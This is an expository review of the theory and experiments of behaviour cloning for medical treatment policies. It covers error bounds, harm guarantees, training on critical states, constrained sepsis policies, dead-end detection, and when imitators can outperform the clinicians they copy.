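The horizon can disappear because Foster and colleagues count errors per course instead of per decision. If the expert is consistent, clone and expert do the same things until their first disagreement, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is treating the patient. A course loses nothing without a disagreement and at most $R$ with one, however early it comes. Minimizing logarithmic loss directly limits the share of courses with a disagreement, because the losses of the decisions in a course add up to the loss of the whole course. That share falls in proportion to $1/n$ at any horizon. If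 one rule covers all steps, a longer course also contains more examples of that rule, so the error per decision can fall as courses grow longer, whereas the classical calculation held it at 1%.

Clinicians vary in their choices, so the last column applies to medicine, and halving the bound takes four times as many patients instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues also prove a finer version of the bound, in which the slowly shrinking term depends on how much the expert's varying choices affect the expected result. If clinicians disagree mainly about treatments that work equally well, that term is small.

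Their experiments used horizons from 50 to 500 steps. As the horizon grew, regret hardly changed for a simulated walking figure and fell slightly in an Atari game. It rose in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy. Each clone had the same network architecture as the expert it copied, which guaranteed realizability, but a hospital cannot guarantee this when the experts are its physicians.

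### Many states and exact doses

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a loss that grows quadratically with the number of steps $H$ if the right action in a state may be different at every step. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $n$ demonstrations, every learner has some task on which it loses at least on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/n$, even if it may question the expert while it learns. This is because the learner has no information about the right action in a state that no demonstration reached at that step. With 1,000 states, 18 decisions and 20,000 courses, the bound is about 16 of the 18 steps, leaving out a constant factor. This agrees with the table, because a separate rule for every step and state makes the set of candidates very large. A developer can avoid the quadratic growth by putting whatever changes over the stay, such as the time since admission, into the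 state and fitting one rule, provided that one rule describes the clinicians.

Doses create a different difficulty because the Hellinger distance ignores how close two actions are. If a physician's exact formula gives an infusion rate of 0.100 and the clone recommends 0.101, the distance treats these simply as different actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a simple setting in which $n$ examples are enough to learn the expert's action to within about $1/n$, yet in the worst case the learner's action almost never equals the expert's exactly. The distance then stays at its maximum, so a bound based on it guarantees nothing.

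The effects of small differences in dose can compound even in tasks where disturbances fade exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. Simchowitz and colleagues construct such tasks, with an expert who is consistent and responds smoothly to changes in the state. For any method that learns from the records alone and returns a similarly smooth and consistent policy, there is such a task on which the policy's error in use is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the expert's records, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of decisions. The factor $1.05^H$ is 2.4 for 18 decisions and about 34 for 72. The bound also applies to offline reinforcement learning.

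The proof uses two possible worlds that a learner could not tell apart from the records. Each has an expert whose corrections steady that world but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not be imitation. A medical version might be a dosing rule that steadies blood pressure if the drug acts quickly but makes it swing more and more widely if the drug acts slowly.

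There are ways out, though few of them suit a hospital:

- Cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes adding noise to the expert's actions while collecting data, which with patients would be an experiment. Natural differences between clinicians may supply some of this spread.
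- The clone can commit to several actions at a time, a technique called action chunking. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that this reduced the growth of errors. For an infusion, it would mean fixing several doses in advance without looking at the patient in between.
- More complex policies, whose randomness depends on the state, also did better in simulation. However, on this deliberately difficult task, no learned policy did as well in the long run as applying no control.

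The last result assumes that the system settles down by itself, which a patient in septic shock may not do. If the system can be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on some tasks no method that learns only from the expert's records can avoid exponentially growing error, whatever type of policy it uses.

Dividing doses into levels, as sepsis researchers commonly do, makes exact agreement possible again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, work out what this costs. If the effects of a wrong dose fade exponentially and the policies change smoothly with the state, the regret is at most of the order of

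$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the largest gap between a real dose and the dose that stands for its level. More patients reduce only the first term. The second calls for narrower levels, and Cao and Xie prove that some error from the division must remain whatever the method. With an open-ended top level, like the one for fluids in Sun and Tang's data, the gap has no fixed limit.

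### A limit on every kind of harm

None of the bounds depends on a particular reward, so cloning does offer a form of safety. If a course of treatment scores 1 when the patient has a stroke and 0 otherwise, the bound limits how much more often the clone's patients can have strokes than the clinicians' patients. The same bound covers kidney failure, doses above the permitted maximum and harms nobody has thought to list, as long as the states and actions record them. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when states contain the full history, the largest possible regret over all rewards between 0 and 1 equals the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of courses.

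Reinforcement learning has no such property, since it comes with no promise about anything that its reward leaves out.

Suppose a hospital has 20,000 recorded courses and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ is 10, which corresponds to about 1,100 candidate policies and 95% confidence. The squared Hellinger distance is then at most 2 × 10 / 20,000 = 0.001. It follows that no harm of any kind can be more than about 3.2 percentage points more frequent under the clone than under the clinicians. For a common harm, that is a useful promise. For a rare one it is not, and a sharper calculation is possible. If a disaster has probability $p$ under the clinicians and $q$ under the clone, then $(\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{p})^2$ cannot exceed the squared distance. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000,

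$$\sqrt{q}\le\sqrt{0.0001}+\sqrt{0.001}\approx 0.0416,\qquad q\le 0.0017$$

The clone could therefore cause the disaster in as many as 17 of 10,000 courses without violating the guarantee.

| Harm per 10,000 courses under the clinicians | Highest rate that the guarantee allows the clone |
|---|---|
| 1,640 (deaths in the dosing example) | about 1,880 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 0 | 10 |

Deaths can rise by at most about 15%, but the rare disaster can become up to 17 times as frequent. A real clone may do much better than these limits, but a rare fault is hard to detect from the records. If a candidate differs from the clinicians' policy only in giving a fatal dose in one course out of 10,000, the 20,000 records are still about 14% as probable under that candidate as under the clinicians' policy, which is weak evidence for choosing among 1,100 candidates. The hospital would need records of about 1.2 million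 courses to lower the limit on the disaster's frequency from 17 to 2 in 10,000.

A log-complexity of 10 is also optimistic. Foster and colleagues show that, for a simple linear model, the squared distance is roughly the number of adjustable weights divided by $n$. Such a model would need 950 weights to connect Sun and Tang's 38 measurements to their 25 actions. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the ceiling for the same disaster would be about 5% of all courses. Neural networks have many more weights, although the number of weights may overstate how flexible a network is.

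The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose that 1% of patients have a rare metabolic disease, and that clinicians never harm them with a certain drug. At a squared distance of 0.001, the clone may harm 10 patients in every 10,000. All 10 could be among the 100 who have the disease, so the clone could harm a tenth of them and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also compares the clone only with the clinicians, so it allows any harm that they routinely cause.

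### When no candidate matches the clinicians

Realizability is the assumption least likely to hold in medicine. A model that uses only the current state cannot represent the choices of a physician who remembers how the patient reacted to a drug yesterday. Hidden confounders can also violate the assumption.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that, in this case, logarithmic loss need not select the candidate closest to the expert. In their examples, the best candidate is at a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, but the selected policy is at a squared distance of order $H\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of decisions, even with unlimited data. With 18 decisions, a best available squared distance of 0.001 could become about 0.018. In the worst case there is no limit, because logarithmic loss rules out the best candidate if it gave zero probability to even one recorded treatment.

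Another estimator, which compares candidates in pairs over whole courses, avoids part of the damage by removing the dependence on the horizon, but it takes too much computation to be practical for large sets of candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that fits the policy one step at a time can avoid a factor of order $H$ in general. Foster and colleagues have a more favourable result for models that are close to the expert by a stricter measure, which heavily penalises giving almost no probability to anything the expert does. A developer who gives every plausible treatment some probability is therefore better protected against a bad fit, but also lets the clone choose treatments that clinicians would not.

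### Copying the moves without the skill

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that even the closest available imitation may be the wrong goal. He sees the appeal of a machine that never does anything its user would not do, which would be a simple way to rule out most catastrophes. But machines and people have different abilities, and a machine that cannot match a person exactly has to approximate.

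Christiano gives the example of a robot learning to stack blocks from a human, who stacks them in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. If the robot is judged by how often it matches the human, its best strategy is to fail every time, because the human fails in 5% of trials but never stacks the blocks that slowly.

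Constant failure also scores best by other standards. It gives the lowest Hellinger distance and the lowest *KL divergence* from the robot to the human. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and its value depends on the order of the two. Logarithmic loss corresponds to the opposite order. It is infinite for everything this robot can do, because the robot never stacks quickly, but if a developer caps the penalty per trial, constant failure again scores best.

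In medicine, a clone can copy a risky decision without the skill that made it safe. Suppose an experienced physician withholds a vasopressor from 1,000 patients with borderline blood pressure. Of these, 200 deteriorate, and she notices in time to rescue them all. A clone also withholds the drug but misses 20 of the 200. It agrees with her on more than 98% of the 1,200 decisions (1,000 to withhold and 200 to rescue), yet 20 patients whom she would have saved come to harm. If a program is worse at noticing deterioration, giving every patient the drug early might be safer, but the cloning objective counts that as an error because the physician never does it.

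One reply is that recommending a dose is unlike stacking blocks, because the same nurse and pump deliver the dose whoever chose it. The clone therefore has every action that the physician has. Christiano suggests a similar arrangement for robots, in which the human demonstrates by operating the robot remotely and so is limited to the outputs the robot can produce. In both cases the demonstrator and the imitator can take the same actions, but they may still differ in what they can notice.

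A second reply is that a flexible enough model with enough records will learn the rescues too. This is correct under realizability, meaning that the model class contains the expert's policy, and the bounds of Foster and colleagues then apply to the whole course, including the rescue. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* notes that an earlier guarantee, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, likewise assumed a learner that could optimise as well as the human. Christiano's objection concerns the case where realizability fails. A better estimator would not necessarily solve the problem there, because the candidate closest to the expert may be the robot that always fails.

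In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced program trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Even if they are right, a mediocre imitator of a good physician can still harm patients.

Christiano's own response is to go back to maximising either the outcome or a person's rating of each action. He considers this sensible but would like to avoid some of its problems. Cloning limits every kind of harm at once, and a treatment program that went back to maximising would lose that limit because it would again depend on somebody's choice of reward. A developer who stays with cloning can at least look for the fault in the vasopressor example. Overall agreement hides it because emergencies are a small part of all decisions, but the clone's error rate is 10% among the 200 patients who deteriorated.

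## Teaching the clone to handle dangerous states

The physician in the vasopressor example rescued every patient who deteriorated, but her clone missed a tenth of them. Clones are generally weakest in emergencies because good clinicians seldom let emergencies arise, which leaves the clone few examples to learn from. Suppose a hospital has records of 20,000 courses of 18 decisions each. If a certain kind of collapse occurs in one course in 2,000 and lasts for two decisions, only 20 of the 360,000 recorded decisions, from ten patients, involve it. If the clinicians learn to prevent half of these collapses, the next 20,000 courses will contain only ten such decisions.

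The difference barely affects the cloning objective. A clone that gave the right response a probability of only 1% in each of the 20 decisions would add about 92 to a total logarithmic loss of about 250,000, assuming the other decisions contribute 0.70 each, as in the dosing example. The clone also needs these examples more than the clinicians did, because its errors can lead it into states that the clinicians avoid.

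### Showing the critical moments more often

Boecking and Philipp respond by changing the mix of training examples. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a cost function $J$ that scores how dangerous each state is. For a patient in rehabilitation, they suggest the distance of the pulse from its resting or ideal value.
2. Score every state in the demonstrations and take the highest score as the limit, $d$.
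3. Choose a margin $\varepsilon$ and mark as critical every state-action pair whose state lies within that margin of the limit: $T^{\varepsilon}=\{(s,a): J(s)\ge d-\varepsilon\}$.
4. Build a training set that draws a share $\alpha$ of its examples from the critical pairs and the remaining $1-\alpha$ from the other pairs.
5. Fit a clone to this set in the usual way, without telling it which examples are critical.

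Suppose 200 of 10,000 recorded decisions are critical. At $\alpha=0.5$, these 200 supply half of the training examples, so each appears 49 times as often as an ordinary decision. A model that cannot fit every state well will then fit the critical states better and the rest somewhat worse.

The method selects by state, not by treatment, so it does not change how often clinicians chose each treatment in a given state. A fully flexible model with unlimited records would therefore learn the same policy at any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. The method helps only when the model or its training is limited. It also adds no new information, and a model trained repeatedly on the same 200 decisions may memorise them.

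A single very dangerous case makes the limit lax and also distorts the choice of critical states. If the highest score is 40 and the margin is 5, every state that scores 35 or more is critical. One extreme patient with a score of 60 would raise the threshold to 55, and half of the training set might then come from that patient alone. The worst recorded states also include those of patients in comfort care. Showing these states more often would teach the clone to withdraw treatment from very ill patients, unless the developer first removes them or records in the state that the goal of care has changed.

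### The car-racing test

Boecking and Philipp did not have enough clinical data, so they used a car-racing game in which the car's position on the track stood for the patient's condition. They measured the distance from the car to the grass on the left, on the right and ahead, and set $\varepsilon$ to 5. Short distances are dangerous, but their formula marks high values as critical. They describe the critical states as those at the edge of the distribution, so they presumably reversed the formula for the game.

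All the agents learned from the same 4,692 state-action pairs and had the same network architecture. Each then drove two full episodes, about 2,000 decisions in total.

| Share of critical examples ($\alpha$) | Mean reward | Mean distance from the edge | Standard deviation of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139.5 | 13.05 | 16.41 |
| 0.1 | 228.9 | 17.30 | 12.87 |
| 0.5 | 697.4 | 21.37 | 11.12 |
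| 0.8 | 549.5 | 20.94 | 14.08 |

The agent with $\alpha=0.5$ kept 64% further from the edge than the agent with $\alpha=0$ and earned five times the reward. But it is unclear what $\alpha=0$ means. The paper describes this agent's demonstrations as unweighted, which would make it an ordinary clone. Read literally, however, the formula for the training set leaves out every critical pair at $\alpha=0$. An ordinary clone would then have an $\alpha$ equal to the natural share of critical pairs, which the paper does not give, and the first row would show only that an agent trained without demonstrations near the edge of the track drives badly there.

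The rise from 0.1 to 0.5 is large and does not depend on this ambiguity, but it was measured over only two episodes per agent. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the smaller difference between 0.5 and 0.8 could easily be chance.

"Safety" in the table is an average distance, so a car could stay further from the edge on average and still leave the track more often. The paper also gives no scores for the expert, so the results cannot show whether any agent matched or outperformed it.

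The paper's larger goal was a program that imitates experts in dangerous states and explores in safe ones to find the best treatment. But all the agents tested learned by imitation alone, so the higher rewards came from better copying. The test therefore supports the more modest claim that, when training is limited, showing a clone more examples from near the danger line can improve both its safety and its performance. This is easy to try on medical records, provided that someone can score the danger of every state.

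### Pushing the expert towards danger

Reweighting cannot help with a danger that no demonstration contains. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore creates dangerous situations while recording the expert. The method is for robots, and the developer must supply a definition of failure, such as hitting an obstacle, and an approximate model of how the robot moves. The method uses these to calculate how close the robot will come to failure from each state if it steers as well as it can against the worst possible disturbance. During recording, the program adds a disturbance to each of the expert's commands to push the robot towards failure. The robot carries out the disturbed commands, but the training data contain the expert's original ones. The expert has to recover repeatedly, and a clone trained in the ordinary way learns from these recoveries.

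In one test, a person flew a small quadrotor between obstacles, and each clone then flew five times through each of four obstacle layouts. The ordinary clone collided in 11 of its 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL clone in none. In a simulation with a wheeled robot, random disturbances did not make the clone safer, so the direction of the disturbance matters.

Stronger pushes made the wheeled robot and simulated aircraft clones safer but worse at their tasks. Raising the largest disturbance from 20% to 60% of the robot's steering range cut collisions from 19% to 7%, but raised the cost of the collision-free runs by about 6%. For the aircraft, stronger pushes cut the share of runs that left the runway from 66% to 11%, but the aircraft strayed further from the centreline in the runs that stayed on it. In Boecking and Philipp's game, safety and reward mostly rose together, but developers should not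 expect this in general. Very strong pushes can also lead to states from which even the expert cannot recover.

A developer could instead leave the clone as it is and add a safety filter that overrides it when failure is near. Ciftci and colleagues tried this on the quadrotor, and the filtered clone still collided in 40% of its flights through two rows of obstacles. The filter intervened too late because its model assumed that the quadrotor tilts the instant it receives a command, when there is actually a delay. A filter on drug doses could fail in the same way if the drug takes longer to act than the model assumes. Even when the filter prevented a collision, the clone had not learned how to get back on course.

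No hospital could use SAFE-GIL on patients, because it would mean altering a physician's doses to make the patients sicker. Physicians could treat simulated patients with their doses altered in the same way, but the simulator would have to be accurate in the states that real records seldom contain.

### Learning from courses marked as bad

Recognising a badly handled case is often easier than scoring the danger of every state. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses a small set of demonstrations marked as unsafe and a large unmarked set that contains both safe and unsafe behaviour. Neither set includes rewards or costs for individual steps.

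Their method first learns a cost for each state-action pair. It adjusts the costs so that a marked course $\tau_N$ tends to have a higher total, $C(\tau_N)$, than an unmarked course $\tau_U$. The model's probability that the marked course is the costlier of the two is

$$p=\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

and training pushes $p$ towards 1. This is sometimes wrong for a particular pair, because some unmarked courses are just as dangerous, but it is right on average. The method then fits a clone to the unmarked set with a penalty for actions that lead to high costs later on. The penalty grows when the clone's choices look costlier than the recorded ones.

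Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, in which robots had to move fast without breaking a speed limit or reach targets without touching hazards. A clone trained on the unmarked set earned high rewards but was often unsafe. OSIL earned similar rewards and did nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best competing method. It used 50 marked courses per task. The researchers tried using fewer on one task, down to five, and OSIL gradually became less safe but remained safer than its competitors.

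The method had an advantage in simulation that it would lack in a hospital. *OSIL* (2026) drew the marked courses at random from the 30% with the highest true cost, according to its appendices. In the walking task, the marked courses had an average cost of 616, compared with 125 for the unmarked set. The marked courses also earned higher rewards than the unmarked ones in all six tasks, so the danger came from reckless behavior that increased reward. If a hospital marked every course that ended in death, it would mostly mark its sickest patients, and the program could learn to identify severe illness as the danger instead of learning which treatments are dangerous. Clinicians would have to review cases and mark those in which the treatment itself was unsafe. Fifty such reviews are feasible, though a hospital with many kinds of error would probably need more.

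Bad examples alone are also not enough. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) proves that a policy that learns only to avoid the marked courses can respect the safety limit without earning more reward than the original policy. If it also imitates the good courses, and the bad ones both break the limit and earn below-average reward, the ideal resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the original and stays within the limit. For example, if 5% of courses are bad and have a 40% survival rate, while the overall rate is 83.6%, removing them would raise survival to about 85.9%. This assumes that some policy can avoid the bad courses entirely, but patients can deteriorate even under good treatment, and no policy can remove that risk.

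### Written and inferred limits

A developer can also write the limits down. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) takes them from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's treatment guidelines. A policy breaks a rule if, for example, it gives high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids. The researchers trained policies using implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, with and without a penalty that aims to keep violations below 10% of decisions. They trained both versions on each of two descriptions of the patient's state, the richer of which accounts for missing measurements.

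| Policy | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Basic state, no limit | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Basic state, with limit | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Richer state, no limit | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Richer state, with limit | 5.3% | 0.662 |

The limit cut violations by more than half with little loss in estimated value, although the values were estimated from old records, not measured by treating patients. A perfect clone would break the rules as often as the clinicians did, in 7.9% of decisions. Some of those violations may have been good medicine, since no guideline can cover every patient.

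Written limits can also be too blunt. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, penalised a sepsis policy whenever it gave more than 2,000 ml of fluid in four hours or more than 1 microgram of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. The policy responded by giving practically no vasopressor at all. They preferred to infer the limits from what clinicians did, using this procedure:

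1. Train a model on the records of 14,313 sepsis patients to predict both the clinicians' treatments and the patients' responses.
2. Ask this model for courses with unrealistically high rewards, so that it sometimes generates reckless treatment.
3. Train a cost function to give the clinicians' courses low costs and the generated courses high ones. The function reads the patient's history as well as the current state.
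4. Train a policy to maximise reward while keeping the total cost below a limit.

They then counted dangerous vasopressor recommendations. The usual dose is 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality.

| Policy | Doses above 0.75 | Changes of more than 0.75 between windows |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.27% | 2.45% |
| Reinforcement learning without limits | 7.44% | 21.00% |
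| With inferred limits | 0% | 0% |

The highest dose that the policy in the last row ever recommended was 0.11. Such a low maximum makes overdoses easy to avoid, which may be why the row looks ideal. Fang and colleagues do not consider the policy too conservative, but 0.11 is at the bottom of the usual range, and a patient in deep shock may need several times as much.

Another of their results does not fit this one. The policy's vasopressor doses differed from the clinicians' by 1.13 on a standard measure of error, the largest error of any policy they compared. A policy that never gave the drug had an error of 0.32. If the policy's doses all lie between 0 and 0.11, its error can be at most 0.43, so the two results presumably use different scales or come from different versions of the policy.

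Inferring limits requires no list of harms, but it requires trusting the clinicians. Fang and colleagues assume that the experts respect limits and earn reward optimally, and acknowledge that this may not be true. Their examples of unsafe treatment come from a model, not from harmed patients. The inferred limits are also ambiguous, because different sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour, as Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) note in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Clinicians may avoid a drug because it is dangerous, because it is expensive, or because nobody on the ward is used to giving it. A program that sees only their choices could treat all three as safety limits and forbid a treatment that would have helped. Papadopoulos and Vouros's program treats unfamiliar states as potentially unsafe and learns actions that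 lead back to familiar ones, without trying to recover the constraints. But to learn those actions, it has to practise in the live environment.

### States from which death is nearly certain

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) need no information about harm beyond whether each patient died or left intensive care alive. They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They look for treatments that lead to dead-ends and do not try to find the best treatment.

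Their program learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. Let $Q_D(s,a)$ be the highest expected total of this reward after treatment $a$ in state $s$. Then $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of death, assuming the best possible care from then on. A policy is secure if it satisfies

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leaves at least an 80% chance of death even with the best later care, a secure policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. A developer can apply this limit to any policy, including a clone.

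The rule strongly limits only very dangerous treatments. A treatment with a 10% risk of death may still be given 90% of the time, even if another carries a 1% risk. In a dead-end, every treatment has a limit of zero, so the rule can't help choose between them. It is useful in the states before a dead-end, where some treatments can still prevent one.

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died. Like Boecking and Philipp, they increased the share of critical examples, adding two from the final moments of patients who died to each training batch of 64. A second network estimated the chance of recovery as a check on the first. When the estimated minimum risk of death reached 25% or the estimated chance of recovery fell to 75%, the program raised a red flag to warn that the patient might die. These thresholds best separated survivors from the patients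 who died.

In the test group, the program flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Red flags lasted longer than eight hours for 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors. The estimated values also began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, which could give clinicians time to act.

Because most patients survive, even a low false-positive rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. At 48 hours before death, the program flagged 2.7% of the dying patients as being in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If these rates apply to the full test group of 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, the program would flag about eight who died and five who lived. If clinicians took the flag as proof that treatment was futile, they might stop treating those five. Fatemi and colleagues warn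 against this use and intend the flags to prompt closer attention.

The program can also wrongly attribute a death to a treatment that staff gave because the patient was severely ill. Fatemi and colleagues reply that patients who died and patients who survived had similar estimated values and organ failure scores before the first flag. That comparison covers only 151 patients and cannot rule out a sign of severity that nobody recorded. Their definition of death also includes the point at which staff disconnect life support or a patient asks to stop treatment, so some flagged decisions may reflect a choice to end care. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the system at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

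*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a later method that estimates the whole range of possible outcomes from a state and judges the state by the worst of them. The method is meant to flag danger earlier, when more treatments could still save the patient.

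## Doing better than the average clinician from the same records

Boecking and Philipp also claim that imitating physicians cannot guarantee optimality. A copy can still do better than the clinicians it copies, as the dosing example shows. If a clone draws its doses at random in the clinicians' proportions, 83.6% of patients survive. If the developer makes the same clone always recommend its most probable dose, everyone gets the medium dose and 85% survive. The training is the same in both cases and includes no information about outcomes.

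The gain depends on the most common choice being a good one. In the version of the example with unrecorded frailty, giving everyone the medium dose lowers survival.

### Independent errors and shared ones

Suppose a condition has one best drug and six inferior ones, and each clinician picks the best drug for 40% of patients. If the clinicians err independently, their mistakes are spread out, and each inferior drug goes to about 10% of patients. A clone that samples from the clinicians' choices is then right 40% of the time, while one that always takes the most common choice is right every time. If the mistakes instead all come from the same outdated textbook, one inferior drug goes to 60% of patients, and the clone that takes the most common choice is always wrong.

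Always taking the most common choice removes stray errors, such as the 1% of probability that a badly fitted clone might put on the very high dose. But it gives up the guarantee against every kind of harm, which covers only a clone that varies its treatments as the clinicians do. Clinicians give the medium dose to 68% of patients, so for a single decision no harm can become more than 1/0.68, or about 1.5, times as frequent. Over 18 such decisions, the limit rises to about 1,000 times. If the clinicians' choices at different steps are independent, only about one patient in 1,000 received the most common treatment at all 18 steps, but the policy would give that course to everyone.

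### Models of clinicians against the clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this idea on the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw a patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, and compared the formula with that psychologist.

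The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. Eighty-six percent of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

The difference between the two correlations has an exact expression:

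$$r_{\text{model}}-r_{\text{judge}}=G R_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_s$ measures how closely the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, $R_e$ how closely the best possible linear formula reproduces the diagnoses, and $G$ how well the two formulas agree. $C$ measures any valid judgement that the psychologist's formula misses. The first term is the gain from consistency, since fatigue doesn't affect the formula, and is about 0.07 for the typical psychologist. The second term is the loss from discarding the judgement that the formula misses, and is about 0.05.

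Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. This composite reached 0.35, and fitting a formula to it lowered the figure to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so fitting a formula could reduce accuracy more than improve it. A model trained to imitate all of a hospital's clinicians resembles the composite, as long as it doesn't reintroduce inconsistency by sampling. It should then beat the typical clinician, but not necessarily the best one, since the most accurate psychologist reached 0.39.

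Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected five such comparisons. Besides the formulas fitted to the judges, Dawes tested formulas with random weights and with equal weights, fixing only the sign of each weight. This test changes how to interpret the comparisons. The table gives average correlations with the truth.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
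|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges every time, but models with random weights did about as well, and models with equal weights did better. So the judges' weighting of the evidence probably contributed little to the models' success. The experts contributed their knowledge of which variables matter and in which direction. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but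 a statistical combination of the features they had noted did.

These were all one-off predictions in which a higher score on a variable always shifted the prediction in the same direction. Treatment is harder because increasing a drug's dose can help up to a point and then harm, and because clinicians make a series of decisions.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Chess has long sequences of decisions, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used it to study when an imitator can surpass every expert in its training data. They first prove that sampling cannot achieve this if all $k$ experts face the same cases and contribute equally. The clone's policy $\bar\pi$ is then the average of the experts' policies $\pi_i$, so for a single decision its expected reward is the average of theirs:

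$$V(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}V(\pi_i)\ \le\ \max_i V(\pi_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest value in it. To get past this limit, the developer lowers the *temperature*, a setting $\tau$ that controls how strongly the program favours its most probable choices. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the clone in the dosing example gives the medium dose to about 84% of patients instead of 68%, and 84.2% of all patients survive. At a temperature near zero, the program always picks the experts' most common choice, which amounts to a majority vote.

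Zhang and colleagues trained models on online chess games played by people rated below a cut-off. At a temperature near zero, the models with cut-offs of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if weak players play reasonably until they blunder and different players blunder in different places.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because its training games showed less variety of moves in the same position. A player rated 1,000 behaves like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the difference between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player is not just random mistakes. If medicine is similar, cloning will help least where clinicians are already good and follow the same protocol, because the errors that remain are more likely to be shared.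 Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the work with a language model that learned invented facts from simulated experts. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. They doubt that real errors are this independent, since people who are not experts often share misconceptions, and they describe a second way to surpass individuals that does not need a majority. It works if experts contribute more examples on the topics they know best. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

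$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on case $x$ and $g(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probability that this expert handled the case.

Hospitals arrange something like this through referral. Suppose that half the patients have heart disease and half have kidney disease, and that specialists choose correctly for 90% of patients in their own field and 50% in the other. A specialist who treated everyone would choose correctly 70% of the time. If referral sends 80% of patients to the right specialist, 82% of the recorded choices are correct, and a clone that samples from the records is equally accurate. The clone does better than any individual doctor, but only as well as the hospital as a whole. The way patients are assigned to doctors can also make the clone less accurate. If the most junior doctors cover the nights, when most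 emergencies arrive, the clone learns to treat emergencies mainly from them.

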